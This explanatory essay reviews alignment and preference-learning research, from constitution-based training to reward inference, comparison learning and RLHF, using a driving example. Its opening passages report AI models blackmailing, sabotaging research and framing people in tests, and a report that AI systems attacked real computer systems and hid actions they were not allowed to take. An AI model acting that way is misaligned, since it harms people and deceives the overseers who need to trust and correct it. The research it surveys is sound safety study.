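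The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged across three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
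| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About the same as the larger set |

The 15% result suggests that imitating good examples may not be enough. Every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test, but copying them barely helped. Examples that also explained the action worked far better.

Training a model to give good advice also improved its own behavior, whereas many people give better advice than they follow. The improvement appeared even though the training and test situations were quite different. In the training examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. In the tests, the AI itself faced that choice.

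Most of this benefit came from the quality of the answers, not their format. Sonnet 4 drafted the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Quality here meant fitting the constitution, so the experiment shows how to give a model a company's view of good behaviour.

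Kutasov and colleagues also tested training on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories about admirable AI characters, many of whom just had difficult conversations. In a separate test, this training lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

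### How far the training carries over

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve the results of broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

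Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less optimistic view from another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

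The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose to describe methods that had carried over surprisingly well, and tested them mostly on small and medium-sized models in a limited set of dilemmas. They also found some that didn't carry over. Lindsey describes the usual result of alignment training, and wrote seven months later, when models were more capable and did more on their own.

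*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that training can carry over. They had AI agents invent post-training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvement also appeared on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

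But each of these problems already had a public test, so somebody had decided which behaviour was unwanted and how to detect it. Many differences between what people do and what they want from machines have no such test. There are several tests for sycophancy, but nobody has built one for whether a chatbot should be kind or frank to someone an hour before a funeral. A developer who trained a model on frank replies to business plans would have to check separately how it treats someone who is grieving.

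## Inferring goals from behaviour

A car that imitates its owner copies the owner's following distance without representing why the owner chose it. Reward inference is meant to identify the reason, so the car can also plan for roads its owner has never driven.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields that developed this idea separately. Economists infer preferences from choices to predict what people would do under conditions that haven't occurred. For example, one team estimated what Danish car buyers value under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then calculated how they would respond to a lower tax. Machine learning researchers infer preferences so that a machine can act on them. The two fields arrived at nearly the same equation for how people choose.

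### From a following distance to a reward

The equation makes better options more probable than worse ones:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta R(y)}}$$

$R(x)$ is the reward of option $x$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is very high they almost always choose the best option. Researchers call someone who fits this equation noisily rational.

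Take an invented driver who is choosing how closely to follow the car in front. A gap of $h$ seconds costs this driver $a h$ in delay, because other cars pull into a long gap, and $b/h$ in unease, which climbs steeply as the gap shrinks. The reward is the total cost with a minus sign:

$$R(h) = -\left(a h + \frac{b}{h}\right)$$

The cost is lowest where its slope, $a - b/h^2$, is zero, so the best gap is $\sqrt{b/a}$. If a driver usually keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds, we can infer that $b/a$ is 1.2², or 1.44. Doubling $a$ and $b$ and halving $\beta$ would not change the probability of any choice, so we can set $a$ to 1.

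Now suppose the same person wants a 2.0-second gap as a passenger. The matching ratio is 2.0², or 4. The table compares four gaps, as if they were the only ones available.

| Gap | Cost when driving (ratio 1.44) | How often the driver picks it, β = 10 | How often, β = 2 | Cost as a passenger (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 2.60 | 8.8% | 22.2% | 5.80 |
| 1.2 s | 2.40 | 64.8% | 33.2% | 4.53 |
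| 1.6 s | 2.50 | 23.8% | 27.1% | 4.10 |
| 2.0 s | 2.72 | 2.6% | 17.5% | 4.00 |

A car that infers 1.44 from the driving and acts on it will keep a 1.2-second gap. The passenger's loss is then 4.53, about 13% higher than the 4.00 at the gap they want.

Lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 2 spreads out the driver's choices, but 1.2 seconds is still the most common choice. Treating the driver as less reliable therefore doesn't move the car towards 2.0 seconds.

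More data doesn't help either. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the ratios 1.44 and 4. With $\beta$ at 10, a single drive at 1.2 seconds makes a ratio of 1.44 about 180 times as probable as a ratio of 4. With $\beta$ at 2, the same drive makes it only about twice as probable, but the evidence adds up over many drives. In both cases the car ends up assigning nearly all the probability to 1.44, which is correct for the driver and wrong for the passenger.

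Economists usually explain the randomness differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, a person may choose perfectly every time, and the choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything the person sees. Our driver might leave 2.0 seconds on some mornings because a child in the back feels sick. A car that treats those mornings as mistakes will ignore a good reason for leaving more room.

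### Misreading and misapplication

Reward inference can go wrong in two ways. In a misreading, the car uses a wrong model of how the person chooses, and so infers a reward the person doesn't have. The second kind of error is a misapplication, where the car correctly infers what the person values while driving but then uses it for a task where they value something else. The 13% loss above is a misapplication, because the driver did have a ratio of 1.44 while driving.

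The same 1.2 seconds could also come from a misreading. Each of the four drivers in this table keeps that gap most often.

| Driver | Ratio they really have | How they choose | Gap that would suit them at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.44 | Judges the gap correctly and usually picks the best | 1.2 s |
| Mistaken | 4 | Perceives 1.2 s as 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Impatient | 4 | Gives later danger only 36% of its weight | 2.0 s |
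| Contrary | 1.44, with costs and benefits swapped | Usually picks the worst | As short or as long as possible |

No amount of driving data would tell them apart. The impatient driver acts on a danger term of 0.36 × 4, which is 1.44. The mistaken driver perceives every gap as five thirds of its real length, so their cost works out as

$$\frac{5h}{3} + \frac{4}{5h/3} = \frac{5}{3}\left(h + \frac{1.44}{h}\right)$$

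This is the content driver's cost multiplied by five thirds, which looks the same as a higher $\beta$. The contrary driver wants the opposite of what the content driver wants and is equally bad at getting it, so the two reversals cancel.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't, in general, rule out the contrary driver. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. The car has to infer both parts from the actions alone.

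Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner could always ignore the reward and produce the observed actions anyway. A driver with this planner would keep a 1.2-second gap whatever they valued.

This would matter little if such explanations were much more complicated than sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour also contains a description of the behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than that:

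- The person values nothing and has a planner that simply outputs what they do.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need details like this for thousands of situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer, and call this a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward, as with the contrary driver, adds hardly any complexity.

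The results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of a person has the shortest possible description, but they would need to know that account first.

None of this matters for predicting traffic. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same paper, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. The difference matters once a car has to act for somebody. A car serving the content driver would keep a 1.2-second gap, while one serving the contrary driver might drive right up to the bumper of the car ahead.

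People judge each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behaviour alone. An engineer can build in some of these. For example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that drivers don't usually try to do badly, which rules out the explanation that a driver is being contrary.

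Choosing between the content driver and the impatient one is harder because it means deciding whether impatience is a bias or part of what the driver values. People disagree about such questions. When researchers asked people which choices in the Allais gambles were rational, their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. An engineer who treats impatience as an error is therefore making a judgement about how people ought to choose, and driving records can't show whether that judgement is right.

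### How wrong the model can be

Every practical system for inferring goals makes an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption is always partly false. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard assumptions can contain without making the inferred goals wrong. They assumed unlimited data, so the failures they found don't come from small samples.

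The assumption that people always choose the best option is the most fragile. If it is wrong in any way, the inferred reward may recommend the wrong behaviour. Assuming noisy rationality is more robust. A system that does so will still find the best behaviour as long as the person, in every situation, picks the best action more often than any other, even if the exact probabilities are quite different from those in the equation.

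The mistaken and impatient drivers don't meet this condition, because the gap they keep most often isn't the one that would suit them. The condition allows for people whose choices vary around their best option, but not for people who consistently miss it in one direction.

A car may also need to do more than find the best behaviour. If road works rule out that option, it has to rank the remaining ones correctly. Skalse and Abate show that the noisy rationality model guarantees the right ranking of all possible behaviours only when its sole error is the value of $\beta$.

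The standard models also assume that the car has accurate information about how much less people value later rewards than immediate ones, and about what each action leads to. If either is wrong, even the behaviour it identifies as best may be wrong. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much depends on the weight given to later rewards, since researchers often choose it arbitrarily. However, they required an exact match, and they expect small errors here to produce similar behaviour rather than disasters.

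Another result is that an inferred reward may recommend the wrong behaviour once actions have different consequences, even if the model of the person is perfect. Letting a machine drive can change the consequences. A car that brakes sooner than its owner is safer 1.2 seconds behind another car than the owner was, so a penalty based on the owner's unease at that distance may be too large for the machine.

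In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate write that a model of human choice will never be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings. They add that the inferred reward has to match what a person wants if the aim is to find out what they want, but not if the aim is only to copy their behaviour better. A carmaker could easily infer a reward in order to copy drivers better, and then advertise it as what drivers want.

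### Learning how people go wrong

A machine might learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the problem with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A machine that models people as noisily rational can't infer that the student underestimated the work. A machine that corrects for the wrong bias could do worse. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

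The researchers simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the researchers used it to infer which rewards the demonstrators wanted. The table shows how much of the available reward a machine would collect by acting on the inferred reward function.

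| How the machine treated the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned the bias, using tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learned the bias with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, but only with an extra assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact calculation obtained 98% of the reward, while the learning methods obtained about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, at least until such networks improve.

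The unassisted version correctly predicted a perfect demonstrator's moves on new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from a nearly perfect planner. But the reward it inferred was almost worthless, so a company that tested its cars only on how well they predict their owners would have picked the wrong version.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that, in general, a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can be worse for inferring their rewards. Inference depends on how the probability of an action differs from one possible reward to another, and a model can be more accurate overall but represent those differences less accurately.

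Biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided that the machine knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several biases and found that this was true of most of them at some strength. The table of following distances shows why. If our driver picked the best of the four gaps every time, they would always keep 1.2 seconds, and any ratio between 0.96 and 1.92 would explain that choice. A noisier driver sometimes picks the other gaps, and how often they pick each one narrows down the ratio.

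In the study's driving example, a car has to merge into another lane. Drivers who planned far ahead merged similarly whatever speed they preferred, so a machine choosing among four possible rewards learned almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on their preferred speed, and those who cared most about speed even left the road to overtake. Watching short-sighted drivers left the machine with about as much uncertainty as narrowing the four rewards down to two would have.

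The benefit disappears if the machine gets the bias wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than not observing them at all. In one case, a short-sighted walker took a small nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further away, and the machine inferred that they didn't much value the larger one. Getting the bias roughly right was often enough to beat the noisy model. For example, a machine that modelled the person as short-sighted did well even when its formula for the short-sightedness was wrong. The people were all simulated, partly because nobody can check the machine's answer against a real person's true reward.

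Researchers are still refining such models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for example, models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others.

### Mistaking a commute for a lesson

A car can also infer the wrong goals from its owner's driving if it mistakes the purpose of the drive. People drive differently when they are teaching a machine, so the car should interpret a lesson differently from a commute, but it may not be able to distinguish the two.

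Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. It already knows that pavement is fine. Someone who is just walking somewhere, and who is allowed on the grass, uses the grass half the time. Someone who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed always walks on it. Now the robot sees a person take the pavement. If it started with even odds and assumes that the person is just walking, it should put the chance that grass is allowed at

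$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If a machine sees a person stay off the grass and assumes that the person is teaching, it infers that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. If the person was only walking, the machine has no basis for this certainty.

It is safer for a robot to mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour than to mistake ordinary behaviour for a lesson. A robot that misses a lesson draws too weak a conclusion, but still one in the right direction. Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share a goal, a robot that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that wrongly expects a lesson. The first robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts to what helps such a robot. With someone who isn't teaching,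 it does at least as well as a robot that expects lessons, because its expectation is correct. The proof assumes that people's attempts to teach don't make things worse.

They then tested this on recorded demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom had been asked to teach. As expected, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching gave worse results than mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour. Surprisingly, assuming ordinary behaviour gave slightly better results even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference could be chance. One reason may be that people don't teach the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit better than the model of ordinary behaviour for only 70% of those asked to teach.

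A car with a "learn my style" button should be careful about treating its owner's driving as a deliberate demonstration. If the owner forgets the button is on and passes a cyclist as usual, a car that interprets this as a demonstration may infer that the owner doesn't care about cyclists.

### A perfect reading of the driver

Suppose researchers built a car that could correctly infer how its owner perceives distance, how far ahead they plan, which impulses they give in to, and whether they are teaching. How well it served the owner as a passenger would still depend on why they wanted a different gap.

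If the owner is the mistaken driver or the impatient one, the car recovers a ratio of 4 and keeps 2.0 seconds. The only problem was that the car misread the owner, so a better model of the person fixes it. This fix works for people who want a machine to drive as they believe they drive, and for people who don't want to pass on a weakness.

If the owner is the content driver, the car again recovers 1.44. This owner enjoys following closely when they are in control and dislikes it when they aren't. A better model only increases the car's confidence in a reward that applies to the owner's driving, not its own. The same happens if the owner wants more room because they distrust the machine, or because they can read while it drives and don't mind arriving later. None of these reasons affects how the owner drives, so even a flawless analysis of their driving can't reveal them.

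Basu and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a car can no longer rely on demonstrations, because people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven.

Reward inference should work much better when the person's role stays the same. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use, researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of the app's recommendations by 16% to 24%. Someone who avoids steep hills when choosing their own route probably wants an app to avoid them too, because they will be travelling either way. The Danish car buyers would also still be car buyers after a tax cut. But replacing a driver with a machine changes the person's role, so it is much less obvious that their preferences would carry over.

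### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to let the reward depend on the role. The car would keep one ratio for its owner as a driver and another for its owner as a passenger. Driving records would determine the first but provide no information about the second, because the passenger's ratio doesn't affect how the owner drives. The car therefore needs data on choices the owner makes as a passenger, such as choosing a setting or asking it to slow down. In our example, a single well-considered choice of 2.0 seconds would be more useful for estimating the passenger's ratio than years of commuting records.

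Basu developed a similar model for learning from comparisons, in which the reward combines several reward functions and the mixture changes with the driving environment. An engineer could treat being a passenger as another condition that changes the mixture.

A passenger's early settings can also mislead, because a new passenger may still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They prove that if the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, an observer can learn which choice is best, but can't always learn how much better it is than the others. Knowing the best choice might be enough to set a following distance on a familiar motorway, but it might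 not be on an icy road, where the car has to know how strongly the passenger feels about delay and danger to find a new balance between them.

A learned correction would let a car estimate how new owners want to be driven from their driving alone. Researchers would record how a large group of people drive and how those same people want to be driven in the same situations, then learn the usual difference. If most people who stay 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead want a gap of 2.0 seconds as passengers, the car would keep a 2.0-second gap for a new owner who drives with a gap of 1.2.

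This could work even though it doesn't explain why people want the longer gap, but it may be wrong for individuals. For an owner who wants exactly the 1.2 seconds they drive at, the corrected car raises the figure from 2.40 to 2.72, again about 13% too high. If the two kinds of owner are equally common, the correction therefore creates the same percentage excess for one group as it removes for the other. The experiments on driving style suggest that the difference also changes with the traffic situation, so one correction for all driving would be too crude.

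The data would also be hard to collect. In the best-performing version of Shah and colleagues' method, 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came from tasks where the researchers already knew the reward. With real drivers, someone would have to find out what thousands of people want before the car could infer a driver's goals without asking.

The third repair is to keep the car uncertain and let the user overrule it. Hadfield-Menell's cooperative robot, which serves a human while still learning what they want, works this way. Milli and Dragan note that after watching a demonstration, such a robot does best by acting on its average estimate of the reward. A car that assigns equal probability to ratios of 1.44 and 4 would use the average, 2.72, and keep a gap of $\sqrt{2.72}$, or about 1.65 seconds. This is about 5% worse than the best gap if the passenger wants 1.2 seconds, and about 2% worse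 if they want 2.0. Knowing the passenger's ratio would improve the result by about 3% on average, so the car should ask if the question would bother the passenger less than that.

This protection fails if the car is uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose it assumes that the same ratio applies to driving and riding, and treats a passenger's request to drop back as evidence about that ratio. Even if the request is 1,000 times as likely from someone with a ratio of 4, about 11 ordinary drives by the owner would cancel out that evidence at a $\beta$ of 2. After a year of watching its owner drive to work, the car would confidently treat the request as a slip. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

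The car must therefore stay uncertain about whether its owner's driving is evidence of how they want to be driven. It should also immediately obey a request to drop back, and work out afterwards what the request implies for other roads. To learn from passengers, it needs a record of what they ask for and when they take over. It also needs to know whether those who didn't object could have done so, since a silent passenger may be content or asleep.

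All three repairs need evidence that driving records don't contain, and most of it must come from the passenger. Some recent work on robots focuses on collecting that evidence efficiently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses targeted explanations to correct a robot's mistaken reward, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses comparisons for people to make when a reward is incomplete.

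## Asking people what they want

A passenger can say which of two rides was better, even if they would never drive in either style themselves. An algorithm can learn a reward function from many such comparisons, without any record of how the passenger drives.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a passenger compares ride A with ride B, and a reward function $r$ gives each ride a score. In the standard model, the passenger chooses A with probability

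$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 95% when A is three points ahead. The formula is the noisily rational model from reward inference, with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Here, though, people judge what a machine might do instead of acting themselves.

The computer starts with a guess at the scores. It then adjusts $r$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

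$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

The invented driver keeps a 1.2-second gap but wants 2.0 seconds as a passenger. The engineer doesn't know about the 2.0 seconds, but assumes that the passenger's dissatisfaction with a gap of $h$ seconds is $k(h + c/h)$, where $c$ is the weight of unease relative to delay and $k$ measures how strongly the passenger feels about both. The passenger compares gaps of 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0 seconds many times, choosing 1.6 over 1.2 in 61% of cases and 1.6 over 3.0 in 56%. The only values that fit both percentages are a $k$ of about 1 and a $c$ of about 4. Dissatisfaction is then lowest at a gap of $\sqrt{4}$, or 2.0 seconds.

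The passenger has never driven with a two-second gap, and none of the test rides used one. A car that learned by imitation would have needed a driver who keeps that gap. But the result depends on the assumed formula. If the passenger's unease actually disappeared at 1.7 seconds, the engineer could see the same two percentages and still choose the wrong gap.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method for goals that people can recognise but not demonstrate. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. One neural network learned from these answers to score behaviour, while another learned to act in ways that scored well. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. In a racing game where players score by overtaking,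 a machine learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars much of the time.

But people can only judge what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard penalty for large joint forces from the robot tasks because viewers couldn't see those forces. A passenger may likewise enjoy a smooth ride without noticing that the car leaves too little room to brake.

Answers can also stop being useful as the machine changes. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program that stood in for a person. A machine trained this way to play Pong, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal. A carmaker would need to keep asking passengers about new versions of its software.

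### Asking why

A comparison gives less information than a demonstration because it records one choice between two options rather than hundreds of small decisions. Basu tried to get more from each comparison by also asking which feature of the ride had mattered most. If a passenger prefers a slow car with a long following distance to a fast car with a short one, they may care about the speed or the distance, and the follow-up question shows which.

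In simulations, a car learned the true reward function faster when it asked people for the reasons behind their choices as well as the choices themselves, even when the simulated people sometimes gave the wrong reason. Letting them skip the question when they were unsure helped further. In a study with real people, Basu found that most participants preferred the driving the car learned with the extra question. Consistently wrong reasons would be more dangerous than occasional mistakes. The users who wrongly named urgency as their reason for wanting help with emails would have taught an assistant to look for urgency instead of what mattered to them.

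A passenger's wishes can also change during a drive. In one of Basu's examples, the passenger first wants the car to let another driver merge, then gets frustrated with that driver and wants to overtake. An algorithm that processes the two answers separately will treat them as inconsistent, so Basu used a linked series of questions to learn the changing mixture of reward functions. The method worked in simulation, but in the user study it did not find significantly different reward functions within individual participants.

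### Starting from the driver's own style

An engineer can also learn from a person's driving without assuming that the person wants a car that drives the same way. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that copies a driver's style and can then make it more cautious or more aggressive. The system was trained on the driving of 30 people, some of them professionals who demonstrated several styles. It summarises each style in three numbers, and it learned how those numbers relate to drivers' scores, from 11 to 55, on a questionnaire about aggressive driving.

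Another 24 people drove on a simulated two-lane highway with light traffic. They then rode in a car that copied their driving style, and in two other versions, one 15 questionnaire points more cautious and one 15 points more aggressive. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one, so neither an exact copy nor a standard shift towards caution would have suited everyone. People who said they drove fast tended to trust the aggressive version more than the copy, which conflicts with the earlier evidence that assertive drivers want a gentler car.

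The system can shift a driving style, but it still has to learn how far to shift it for each person. It could learn this by asking people to compare styles. If the car starts from the driver's own style, the size of the shift would be the only number left to learn, so a few questions might be enough.

That saving depends on the scale covering the behaviour the person wants to change. In this system, moving towards caution made the car drive more slowly and change lanes less often, but did not significantly alter the smallest distance it kept from the car ahead. Schrum and colleagues suggest this is because drivers on their highway could always change lanes instead of following closely. A tailgater who asked for a more cautious car could therefore get one that drove more slowly but still came just as close to the car ahead.

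### Showing first, then comparing

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to train InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, which gave between six and 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitated the demonstrations.

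Contractors preferred the finished model's answers to those of the imitation-only model 73% of the time. This is to be expected, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. The result doesn't cleanly test comparisons against demonstrations, because the finished model had learned from both. The contractors also graded the finished model by the same kind of choice that had been used to train it.

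It is less clear whose wishes the model learned. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers also influenced the answers, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

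The contractors' instructions made a difference. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". The researchers also suspect that telling contractors to reward humility taught the model to hedge. InstructGPT replied, for example, that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

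### Choices against written instructions

Someone who wants an AI agent to act for them can describe their preferences or let the agent see their past choices. Ellis and Huang compared the two using lotteries. Each of 267 Americans picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs. They could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they picked from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would judge the AI against these choices. One set of choices, either their own or an AI's, determined their bonus, so they had a reason to take each task seriously.

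The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often it predicted a person's later choices.

| What Claude knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices predicted later ones significantly better than instructions did. Two choices predicted as well as the instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal patterns like the one Allais described. Two choices from easy pairs did not, because nearly everyone chooses the same option in those.

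The average advantage of choices over instructions, three percentage points, is less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger relative to the total gains, since choices improved Claude's accuracy by nine points over having no information, and instructions improved it by six. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest.

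People were poor at telling which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.133). Most picked the method they believed was at least as good as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about which was better. Those who relied on their instructions thought the instructions predicted better than their choices, but on average the choices predicted better.

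"Better" in all these results means closer to what the person later chose for themselves. The experiment therefore relies again on the matching assumption that people want an AI to choose as they do. Suppose someone knows that they grab any guaranteed payment and later regret it, so they write, "Always take the higher average payment." In the second round, they grab the guaranteed payment again. An AI that predicts this lapse is scored as right, while one that follows the instruction is scored as wrong, even though it did what its user asked.

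The assumption is more reasonable for lotteries than for cars, because the person receives the winnings whoever chooses and doesn't change roles, as a driver does on becoming a passenger. But the assumption still affects how to explain the result. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that Claude could write instructions that predicted about as well as the choices did. But Claude was summarising those choices, so its instructions would naturally agree with them, and they don't show what the person had been trying to say.

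Written instructions did worst for people whose choices followed Allais-type patterns. Each such pattern lowered the accuracy of instructions by about four points and that of past choices by less than three. The two methods did about equally well for people who showed none of these patterns. Ellis and Huang suggest that some people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Another possibility is that these people want an AI to be more consistent than they are.

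Researchers could help decide between these explanations by asking people about the choices, roughly a quarter of the total, where Claude predicted one thing from the instructions and another from past behaviour. They could show people both options and ask which one they would want the AI to take. Developers already have to resolve such conflicts. When Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information and the two disagreed, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

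### What a question has to fix

A person can give opposite answers to questions that sound almost the same. Suppose a driverless car approaches someone standing at the kerb near a bus stop, who may want to cross. The car can stop and wait, or slow down and carry on. The table shows how Mina, an invented person, might answer when an interviewer changes one detail at a time.

| What changes | Question | Mina's answer |
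|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a passenger, late for work | Carry on |
| | You are the person at the kerb | Stop |
| One case or a rule | What should your car do this morning? | Carry on |
| | What should every car in town do? | Stop |
| Imagined or experienced | Imagine owning a car that always stops | Stop |
| | You have owned one for a month, and it stops for everyone waiting for a bus | Carry on |
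| Immediate or later | Your car has just carried on, and you were on time | Carry on |
| | A week later, you learn that the person had been about to step out | Stop |

Mina isn't being dishonest or careless. She faces delay as a passenger and danger at the kerb. When she considers a rule for the whole town, she thinks of children and older people, whom she may not have pictured in the single case. She learns about false alarms from the month of riding, and about a risk she hadn't noticed from the later news. If she owned the car but wasn't in it, she might think mainly about who would pay for an accident.

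Mixing these answers can hide strong preferences. Suppose carrying on scores two points more than stopping when Mina is a passenger and two points less when she is a pedestrian. Under the comparison model, she chooses to carry on 88% of the time as a passenger and 12% as a pedestrian. If an engineer asks equally often about each role but doesn't record which is which, she chooses to carry on in half the comparisons overall. The fitted scores are then equal, as if Mina didn't care. Recording the role would let the engineer learn both preferences, but the car would still need a rule for when passenger and pedestrian disagree.

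The result can even reverse depending on whether researchers look at which reply people scored highest or at average scores. In the PRISM conversations, people scored replies out of 100, and the model with the highest-scoring reply continued the conversation. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that ruder replies were more likely to score highest, mainly in conversations about controversial subjects. But ruder replies received lower scores on average.

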